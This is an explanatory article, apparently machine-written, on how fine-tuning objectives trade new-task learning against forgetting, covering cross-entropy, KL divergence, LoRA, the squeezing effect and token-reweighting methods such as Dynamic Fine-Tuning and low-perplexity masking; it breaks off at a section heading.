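# Fitting power and locality of change in fine-tuning objectives

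## What do fitting power and locality mean in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model on a relatively small set of examples, usually to give it a new skill, a body of knowledge or a manner of answering. A language model fine-tuned to answer legal questions may get worse at mathematics, or begin to answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse, even though no training example involved either. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is drastic. One family of remedies reduces forgetting by fitting the examples less aggressively. But a model that learns less also tends to forget less, so it can be hard to tell whether a remedy protects earlier abilities or only limits learning.

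### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability close to 1 and spreads the remainder over thousands of other tokens. To produce an answer, software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine all the probabilities together, and training consists of adjusting the weights. "Base model" here means the model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question, even if it had already gone through safety training. (Elsewhere the term often means a model trained on raw text and nothing more.)

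Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers token by token. The objective, or loss, is the quantity that training minimises, and for SFT the standard objective is cross-entropy. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it for a prompt x and an example answer y as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

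where θ stands for the weights, π for the probability that the model gives to the token, and y with the subscript "<t" for the part of the example answer that comes before token t. With natural logarithms, an example token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss reaches zero only when every example token has a probability of 1. Training therefore always has something left to push on, and the tokens that the model found least likely contribute the most.

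In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. RL is on-policy because the answers come from the current model, whereas SFT on answers from people or other models is off-policy.

In both cases training moves the weights in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual rate for SFT at a tenth to a hundredth of the rate for pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. For the open model OLMo 2, for example, the rate peaked at 0.0003 in pretraining and was 0.00001 in SFT.

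Another way to limit the change is to restrict which weights training can adjust. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. A d by k weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory and storage, and other researchers later studied LoRA's effect on forgetting. Training few weights does not by itself keep a change local, because every input still passes through the altered matrices.

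### How far a model has moved

The usual measure of the distance between two models' probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i} P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that only three tokens can follow some question, and compare a base model with two invented fine-tuned versions of it:

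| Next token | Base model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.0999 |
| Perhaps | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| KL with the base model first | | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| KL with the tuned model first | | 0.37 | 0.39 |

For version 1 with the base model first, the sum is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.09) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.01), which comes to −0.294 + 0.597 + 0.230 = 0.533. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37. The order matters more for version 2, which gives "Perhaps" almost no probability. With the base model first, the divergence is nearly double that of version 1, because the formula averages over the base model's outputs, and one in ten of those is "Perhaps". With the tuned model first, the divergence hardly changes, because the tuned model almost never produces "Perhaps".

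Forward KL takes the fixed distribution as its first argument, and it is large when the model in training gives low probability to outcomes that are common under that distribution. Reverse KL swaps the arguments, and it is large when the model gives high probability to outcomes that are rare under the fixed distribution. Most RL from human feedback includes a reverse KL penalty measured against the model from which training started. Lambert shows that SFT, by minimising cross-entropy, minimises the forward KL between the example answers and the model. The fixed distribution here is that of the example answers rather than the base model, so nothing in plain SFT rewards staying close to the base model. Whatever stays unchanged does so because training started from the base model and took small steps.

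### Fitting power and three kinds of locality

Fitting power is how strongly an objective, together with its training settings, pushes the model to reproduce the training examples. Plain cross-entropy at a high learning rate over several passes has high fitting power. Researchers reduce it by giving some tokens less weight in the loss, penalizing divergence from the base model, restricting the trainable weights, or lowering the learning rate. Replay works somewhat differently. It mixes old data or the old model's own text into the new training, and these added examples pull the model back toward its earlier behavior.

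Locality of change is the degree to which fine-tuning leaves a model's behaviour unchanged on inputs unrelated to the training examples. What counts as unrelated depends on the purpose of the training. Someone who trains a model on bar-exam questions hopes its answers to other legal questions will also improve, but does not want its arithmetic to change.

Locality can mean three things. The strictest is output locality, which means that the model gives the same probabilities, or at least the same answers, on unrelated inputs as it did before fine-tuning. Retained capability means only that the model still solves the problems it used to solve. Retained safety behaviour means that it still refuses what it used to refuse and is no easier to talk out of refusing.

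Perfect output locality would guarantee the other two. But real measurements of it average over a sample of inputs, and a small average can hide a large change on the rare requests that matter for safety. Conversely, a model can keep its capabilities while its outputs change a good deal, since most questions have many good answers. A stable test score can also hide forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the individual questions that flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On an invented test of 1,000 questions with four options each, a model could score 70% both before and after training while 80 questions flip in each direction. Some flips happen by chance, because a model that guesses will sometimes guess right the first time and wrong the second. Of the 8% of questions that went from right to wrong, the paper's formula attributes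 3 percentage points to chance, which leaves 5 as forgetting.

Fine-tuning can also affect capability and safety differently, and some capabilities more than others. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 1,501 bar-exam questions with explanations. Its score on bar-exam questions rose from 49.7% to 73.0%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, went from 71.8% to 71.6%, so the change would have looked local on that test alone. But its score fell from 77.2% to 65.2% on a test of refusing harmful prompts, and from 72.3% to 52.9% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The form of the test explains part of this. To pick from a fixed list, the model only has to rank the right option above a few others, whereas a worked solution can fail at any of several hundred tokens. At the highest learning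 rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests with free-form answers and by 3 to 8 on tests with fixed options. They leave open how much of the drop comes from losing knowledge and how much from difficulty retrieving it.

A model can also keep its safety behaviour while losing its other behaviour. For example, a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would still score perfectly on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

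### Comparing objectives at equal gain

A model trained with a learning rate of zero learns nothing and forgets nothing. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) call it "trivial" that models which change less will forget less. Preserving more of the base model is therefore little evidence in an objective's favour if the model also learned less. The useful questions are whether an objective with less fitting power preserves more of the base model's outputs, capabilities and safety behaviour at equal new-task gain, and how much it limits the gain a model can achieve.

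New-task gain is the improvement on the trained task, in percentage points over the base model. Retention is how much of the base model's performance on other tasks survives, and forgetting is the loss of it. The training loss cannot replace the test score as a common yardstick, because each objective defines its own loss. An invented example with two methods, each run at three settings, shows what goes wrong without matching:

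| Method and setting | New-task gain | Change on other tasks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | +10 | −1 | 9 |
| A, middle | +20 | −6 | 14 |
| A, strong | +24 | −16 | 8 |
| B, weak | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| B, middle | +10 | −2 | 8 |
| B, strong | +20 | −3 | 17 |

Suppose A is ordinary SFT and B is a new, gentler objective. A researcher picks the setting of A with the best new-task score, runs B at its middle setting, and reports that B forgets 2 points while A forgets 16. But B also learned less than half as much. When both gain 10 points on the new task, A forgets less (1 point against B's 2), but when both gain 20, B forgets less (3 points against A's 6).

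The fullest way to compare methods is to plot each one's trade-off curve, with new-task performance on one axis and performance on other tasks on the other. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with SFT and with RL under varied settings and traced each method's Pareto frontier, which consists of the models that no other model from that method beat on the new task without forgetting more. A method whose frontier lies above the other's throughout has the better trade-off, but often neither does. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on a coding test (0.498 against 0.497) and forgot less. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning had the slightly better curve. Lower ranks forgot less in both domains but also learned less, so their results are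 different points on a trade-off curve rather than evidence of a better curve.

Curves take many training runs, so Joshi and colleagues also use two shortcuts. One is to fix a forgetting budget, such as an average drop of 2 points on other tasks, and find the largest gain within it. This suits a developer who knows how much loss is tolerable, but the result can depend on the budget chosen. In the table, A wins with a budget of 1 point and B wins with a budget of 3. The budget also affects the comparison in real data. On the bar-exam task with a 2-point budget, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, gained 8.6. With a 3-point budget, SFT stayed at 7.3 and self-distillation rose to 18.5.

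The other shortcut adds the gain to the change on other tasks and picks the setting with the highest sum, which in the table favours B by 17 to 14. This counts a point on the new task as much as a point on the average of everything else. Joshi and colleagues average nine groups of tests, so the 12-point fall in refusals after bar-exam training lowers their average by only 1.3 points, and the sum selected that bar-exam model as the SFT setting. A separate budget for safety behaviour seems safer than counting it as one-ninth of an average.

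### From addition sums to language models

The problem is much older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits its discovery to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) and to Roger Ratcliff. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9 until it knew them all. Then they trained it on the corresponding sums with two. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's score on the old sums had dropped from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and 0% by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

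French's review attributes the collapse to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise to new inputs. The review reports two findings that still bear on language models. Networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, so a failed test did not prove that the knowledge was gone, although later work also found deeper losses. And when researchers first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. Pretraining on a vast sample of human text ought to give language models some of that protection, but it has not given them enough. OpenAI used a form of replay for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, mixing pretraining text into the RL "to fix the performance regressions on public NLP datasets" (quoted by Lambert).

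Four kinds of evidence bear on the question. Forgetting experiments train a model on one task and test it on others. They often vary the objective, so they come closest to comparing objectives at equal gain. Measurements of the alignment tax record which other capabilities a model loses when developers train it to be helpful, harmless or honest. Fact-editing benchmarks change one stored fact and check whether the answers to unrelated questions change, which is nearly a direct test of output locality. Studies of weakened refusals track the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

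## Why does training on one example change answers to others?

A model's answers all come from the same weights, so a training step that raises the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of some others. For a single small step, a short formula gives the size and direction of each change.

### One step of training

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes with each weight. Let g with the subscript u be the gradient of the log-probability of the example answer in training, and g with the subscript o the gradient of the log-probability of some other answer to some other prompt. Cross-entropy is minus the log-probability, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η adds η times the first gradient to the weights. If the step is small, the log-probability of the other answer changes by

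$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) \approx \eta \; g_o \cdot g_u$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the weight changes that raise the training answer's probability also raise the other answer's, the sum is positive and the other answer becomes more likely. If they lower it, the sum is negative and the other answer becomes less likely. If the sum is zero, the step doesn't change the other answer's probability, to first order.

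Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived this formula in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to find which training examples help or harm a given prediction. They tested it on a 240,000-weight network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images at individual training steps. The correlation was 0.978. The training images that most harmed the prediction for a test image tended to resemble that image pixel by pixel.

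The sign of the inner product also seems to matter in language models. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. Among the previously correct questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions, most of the forgetting occurred in the third with the strongest opposition.

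Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that steps along a running average of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight, so the formula needs the actual weight change in place of ηg. In the three language model families that *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) covers, the accumulated gradients lowered the probability of old answers over the course of training, while the current gradient tended to protect it. Most of the harm came from older gradients of the new task, so an example can keep affecting other answers for some time after its own step.

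### Why surprising tokens push hardest

Just before it produces probabilities, a model gives every token a score called a logit, written z. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy on an example token y is therefore

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the loss, −log p, with respect to the logit of the example token y is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives y. For any other token, the derivative is that token's probability. The upward push on y's logit therefore has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 if the model already gave y a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 if it gave y a probability of 0.01.

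*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the one-step formula into three factors. These are the push on the training example's logits, a measure of how similarly the two inputs depend on the weights, and a term from the model's current probabilities on the other input. At any given state of the model, the objective affects only the push. A different loss can weaken or redirect the push, but it cannot change which inputs depend on the same weights.

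The similarity factor explains some side effects of training. In a network trained on handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9. Ren and Sutherland found a similar effect when they fine-tuned six small language models on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. Given one training question, the models became more likely to produce the answer to a different training question, although no example paired the two. They suggest this is one source of hallucination after fine-tuning.

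### A worked example with two weights

Take a classifier that answers "yes" with probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The unrelated input is (1, 0), its correct answer is "yes", and the classifier gives that answer a probability of 0.90. Only the first weight matters for this input, so w₁ must be 2.197. Now train for one step on the input (1, 1) with the label "no" and a learning rate of 1. Each weight falls by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to "no". The second weight determines whether that label came as a surprise:

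| | Surprising label | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| Second weight before the step | 2.398 | −2.603 |
| Probability of the training label before | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Fall in each weight | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the training label after | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Correct answer on the unrelated input, before | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct answer on the unrelated input, after | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The surprising label lowers w₁ to 1.207, which gives σ(w₁) = 0.77, while the expected label lowers it only to 1.797, which gives 0.86. The drop in probability comes entirely from the shared first weight. The prediction for an input of (1, −1) would not have changed, since its score is w₁ − w₂ and both weights fall by the same amount. If the training label had been "yes", the probability of the correct answer on (1, 0) would have risen.

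A learning rate of 1 is too large for the first-order formula to be accurate. For the surprising label, the formula predicts a change in log-probability of −0.1 × 0.99 = −0.099, while the actual change is −0.156. At a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted and actual changes agree to within half a percent.

In both columns of the table, the score on the training input moves exactly twice as far as the score on the unrelated one. Halving the push on surprising labels would therefore halve both the learning and the damage at each step, and after enough steps the classifier would arrive at the same place. Weakening the push on surprising tokens can improve the trade-off only if those tokens do more damage per unit of learning than others. That may well be true of a real network, but it doesn't follow from the size of the gradient.

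### An upper limit on forgetting per step

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned the same reasoning into a general bound. The paper defines forgetting at a step as the increase in the average loss on old tasks. The proof assumes that the model ends in a softmax, that the inputs are bounded, that the weights stay bounded during training, and that the nonlinear functions between layers have bounded first and second derivatives. It also assumes plain gradient descent on small batches, although the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam.

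Under these assumptions three constants exist. G limits the length of the gradient of any old answer's log-probability, H limits its curvature, and M limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the current batch. A second-order Taylor expansion then shows that no old answer's log-probability can change by more than

$$\eta \, G \, \lVert g \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} \eta^2 H \, \lVert g \rVert^2$$

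because an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).

The next step ties the length of g to the loss. For one token, that length is at most M times the distance between the model's probabilities and the target, which puts all its probability on the example token. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence from target to model, and the KL divergence is never larger than the cross-entropy. Averaging over the tokens and examples of a batch with loss L preserves the inequality, so the length of g is at most M√(2L). Substituting this gives

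$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le \sqrt{2}\, G M \, \eta \sqrt{L} + H M^2 \eta^2 L$$

For small learning rates the first term dominates, so forgetting per step is at most on the order of the learning rate times the square root of the batch loss. Prashant and colleagues used this bound to build a learning-rate schedule with smaller steps when the loss is high. They state that they do not try to show the bound is tight.

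There are good reasons to think it is loose. Cauchy–Schwarz discards direction, so the bound is the same for a batch that conflicts with old knowledge, one that has nothing to do with it and one that reinforces it. The square root of the loss also tracks the actual push only roughly:

| Probability of the example token | Push on its logit, 1 − p | Loss | √(2 × loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
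| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 3.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 4.29 |

The push hardly changes between the last two rows, yet the bound grows by 41%. The bound's constants are also unknown for any real model, so we cannot use it to predict how many points a benchmark score will lose. It does give us a reason to suspect high-loss batches, but experiments have to confirm that suspicion.

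### The squeezing effect

Plain SFT directly raises only the probability of the example answers, and other answers lose probability because the total must stay at 1. Some objectives also directly lower the probability of particular answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. Ren and Sutherland found that the probability removed from a rejected answer goes mostly to whatever was already most likely under the model, which they call the squeezing effect.

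It follows from the same derivatives with the sign reversed. The logit of the rejected token falls by η(1 − p), and the logit of each other token rises by η times that token's own probability. The likeliest token therefore gets the biggest lift. When the softmax rescales everything to add up to 1, tokens with a small lift can end up lower than they began. Here is an invented case with four tokens and a step size of 1:

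| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.10. Nearly all of that comes from B and C, which weren't in the training example. Pushing down A spreads its probability over all the others. For a simple model in which only the last layer learns, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. Whether the remaining tokens gain or lose depends on how peaked the probabilities are and how unlikely the rejected token was.

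Their DPO experiments fit this account. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of nearly every answer they tracked fell, including the preferred ones. The exception was the sequence made of the model's own top choice at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. They then tried training on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO, so that the later downward push would not apply to very unlikely text. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. Before DPO, the figure was 47% for each judge. However, the proof covers only a downward push in isolation. In DPO, the upward push on the preferred answer can offset it wherever the two answers still share the same preceding text.

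Rejected answers written by people or other models are often ones to which the model assigns low probability, like D. Answers the model has just produced are usually more like A, which gives on-policy training some protection. Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) later extended the analysis to GRPO, a form of RL.

### Erased or no longer elicited

All of this concerns the probabilities of answers, but an answer can become very unlikely while the weights still hold the knowledge behind it, as the quick relearning in early networks suggested. Whether knowledge is hidden or erased matters for judging objectives, because a few examples may bring back hidden knowledge, whereas a model has to learn erased knowledge again.

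Kotha and colleagues' 2024 work on implicit inference gave an early sign that much forgetting is hidden. It showed that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps and 96% for the copy taken at the end of the fine-tuning. The retraining contained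 no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

Zheng and colleagues report a similar rebound for safety. Training on ten examples lowered the refusal score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals of harmful requests raised it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the birthday result because ten examples might be enough to teach a capable model to refuse from scratch, whereas nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from examples about other people.

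Palit and colleagues' explanation of how new facts could hide old ones depends on the inner product. Questions such as "The hometown of X is" resemble one another, so their internal representations share a large common part. If the answers in the new data all come from one region of the vocabulary, every training step pushes that common part toward the region, which shifts the model's answers to the old questions toward it too. In their synthetic experiment, recall of the old facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones, partly recovered without any replay of old data, and then declined slowly. When they subtracted the average shift from the logits of the old answers, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes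 one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shrinking hurts their recall too, and further training reverses the shift.

The recovery does not always happen. Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and tracked facts that it already knew. Recall of these facts came back when the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, but kept falling when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased them. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. *A Step Towards Forgetting* reports a related pattern, in which old answers lost probability to text outside the set of possible answers, while the models usually got better at telling the possible answers apart.

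Real erasure also occurs, but more slowly. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on text from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the rules. The model soon stopped producing text that used the other half, but it lost the ability to interpret such text only after orders of magnitude more steps. In a second experiment, they trained a model on English and French and then continued with English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. It recovered French at once if they reintroduced it before about step 100, but relearned it much less readily after that.

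Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of the internal representation to noise. Adam makes every step roughly as large as the learning rate, η. If t steps all point the same way, a weight moves about ηt. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel and the weight moves about η√t. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. As predicted, in runs at three learning rates, the time until the behaviour disappeared followed 1/η and the time until the representation degraded followed 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing the behaviour takes ten times as many steps and erasing the representation takes a hundred times as many. A penalty that pulled the weights toward their original values could prevent the erasure but did not change the early suppression. They warn that after safety training, a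 model that has stopped showing an unwanted behaviour may still contain everything needed to produce it.

How much a model forgets may also depend on its spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, point out that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset might have none left, so it could learn new information only by overwriting old information. A gentler objective could then slow the overwriting, but it could not give the model enough capacity to hold both the old and the new information.

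## Does giving surprising tokens less weight reduce forgetting?

Giving surprising tokens less weight sometimes reduces forgetting. In some experiments, models kept nearly all their earlier abilities and gained almost as much on the new task as with ordinary SFT. In others, the best-known version of the method made models learn less and forget more. The outcome depends on how well the model already knows the subject and on which tokens get less weight.

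The methods all multiply the cross-entropy of each token by some weight m. *PriFT* (2026) gives the general form:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m_t \ge 0$$

When every m is 1, this is ordinary SFT. Most methods compute the weight from the probability the model gives the example token, or from the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how spread out the probability is over the possible tokens.

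### From −log p to −p

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compare losses from a single family. If p is the probability of the example token, the loss is

$$f(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes −log p, which is cross-entropy. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which Li, Qiu and colleagues write as −p because the constant has no effect on training.

The slope of f with respect to p is −p^(α−1), and the slope of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two and dropping the minus sign gives the size of the upward push on that logit:

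$$W(p) = p^{\alpha}(1 - p)$$

| Probability of the example token | Push with cross-entropy (α near 0) | Push with −p (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Cross-entropy pushes about 2.5 times as hard on a token with probability 0.01 as on one with probability 0.6. The loss −p, where p is the token's probability, pushes 24 times as hard on the token at 0.6 as on the one at 0.01. The two losses hardly differ for tokens that the model already finds likely. If training changed only the example token's logit, in very small steps, −p would need 1.25 times as many steps as cross-entropy to raise the token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, and 19 times as many to raise it from 0.01 to 0.5.

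Li, Qiu and colleagues tested these losses with 8 models on 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. The best loss depended on how much the model already knew about the domain, which they call the model-capability continuum. They estimated this knowledge from the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the training answers before fine-tuning.

| Training domain | Average token probability before training | Model | Score with cross-entropy | Score with −p |
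|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | about 0.5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, training with −p made the model worse. A measure of how closely its answers resembled the correct ones fell from 44.9 to 10.2, while training with cross-entropy raised it to 82.5. In mathematics, the advantage of −p grew with model size across Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion weights, which fits the idea that the loss relies on what a model already knows. Plain cross-entropy also did well in mathematics once Li, Qiu and colleagues dropped every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 38.2, so the unlikely tokens, rather than the logarithm itself, seem to have caused the damage under cross-entropy.

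All of these scores measure how well a model learned the target domain, not how much it forgot. A loss that ignores unlikely tokens could raise mathematics scores by filtering out noise in the training answers and still damage unrelated abilities.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, had reached essentially the same loss as −p by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. Suppose an RL system pays a reward of 1 whenever the model reproduces the example answer y* exactly, and nothing otherwise. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.01, it produces the answer about once in 100 attempts, so on average the update is a hundredth of the SFT update. To match SFT, the reward would have to be 100. In general, write P(y) for the probability that the model gives to an answer y, and R(y) for the reward. The gradient that SFT follows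 is then

$$\nabla \log P(y^*) = \sum_{y} P(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log P(y), \qquad R(y^*) = \frac{1}{P(y^*)}, \quad R(y) = 0 \text{ for all other answers}$$

SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward of one divided by the answer's probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that such large rewards for unlikely answers destabilise training and cause overfitting. Their Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss by the probability, which cancels the division. The equivalence holds, but it doesn't show that the division does any harm, so the case for DFT has to rest on experiments. A reward of 100 for an answer with probability 0.01 only offsets how rarely the model would sample the answer, and the gradient on any one token's logit still never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

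The probability of a whole answer is usually tiny, so DFT weights each token by its own probability and holds that weight constant while computing the gradient. Since p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, each step is the same as if the loss for each token were −p. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests. The average rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. When they weighted by the probability of the whole answer, the average was 15.8, almost the same as before training.

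Some of this gain may come from a narrower range of outputs rather than better mathematics. The tests drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token makes fewer slips. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training but had the models always take the most likely token. On 500 problems from MATH, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 61.6 with SFT and 59.2 with DFT, whereas Wu, Zhou and colleagues had found 43.8 with SFT and 64.9 with DFT using random draws. DFT still led by 65.4 to 53.4 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but SFT led by 24.0 to 15.5 on Llama-3.1-8B.

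The loss −p narrows the model's outputs. Suppose that at some point 60% of the training answers continue with token A and 40% with token B. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The average of −p is lowest when A has a probability of 1, because moving probability from B to A lowers the loss on the 60% by more than it raises it on the 40%. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows more generally that weights recomputed during training sharpen the model's distribution step by step. Weights fixed before training instead lead to a specific blend of the training data and the original model. For example, if the original model gave A 0.3 and B 0.6, and those probabilities were used as fixed weights, the loss would be lowest at 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B.

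### Masking the unlikely tokens

A blunter method gives unlikely tokens no weight. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) ran the original model over the training answers once and masked every token with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so this masked tokens with a probability below 0.4, which made up 20 to 24% of the total. They trained with LoRA on short Python problems (the MBPP dataset) or on MATH, then evaluated each model on the other dataset and on three further tests.

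Masking appears to reduce forgetting greatly. After ordinary training on the Python problems, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, had scores on the other tests that fell by an average of 38.2% of their starting values. With masking, they rose by 0.4%. Llama 3 8B's scores fell by 34.7% with ordinary training and 0.2% with masking.

However, ordinary fine-tuning also lowered the score on the target task in all four of the main comparisons, by as much as 23%, so masking was compared with training runs that had gone wrong. The masked Gemma model did not improve on the Python problems, and the masked Llama model improved by 3.2% of its starting score. Lowering the learning rate gave much of the same benefit. At a two-hundredth of the original rate, unmasked training lowered the Llama model's score on the other tests by only 1.6% and raised its target score by 1.3%.

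The control experiments gave mixed results. Masking a random quarter of the tokens cut Gemma's average drop on the other tests from 38.2% to 8.6%, even though it left about three-quarters of the unlikely tokens in place. This is evidence against the idea that unlikely tokens alone cause the forgetting. However, masking the unlikely tokens was the only version that avoided a large drop on the target task, where random masking still lowered performance by 15.6%.

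Wu, Tam and colleagues also tested whether masking helps only because it keeps the weights close to where they began. In the Llama model, masking reduced the length of the overall change in the weights from 17.75 to 0.55. They then restrained ordinary training with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, until the change was 0.54. The target task improved by 2.9%, compared with 3.1% with masking in the same comparison, but scores on the other tests fell by 11.2% instead of rising by 1.9%. This is some evidence that training on unlikely tokens does more damage to other abilities for the same gain on the target task, though both gains are small.

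### Weighting whole examples

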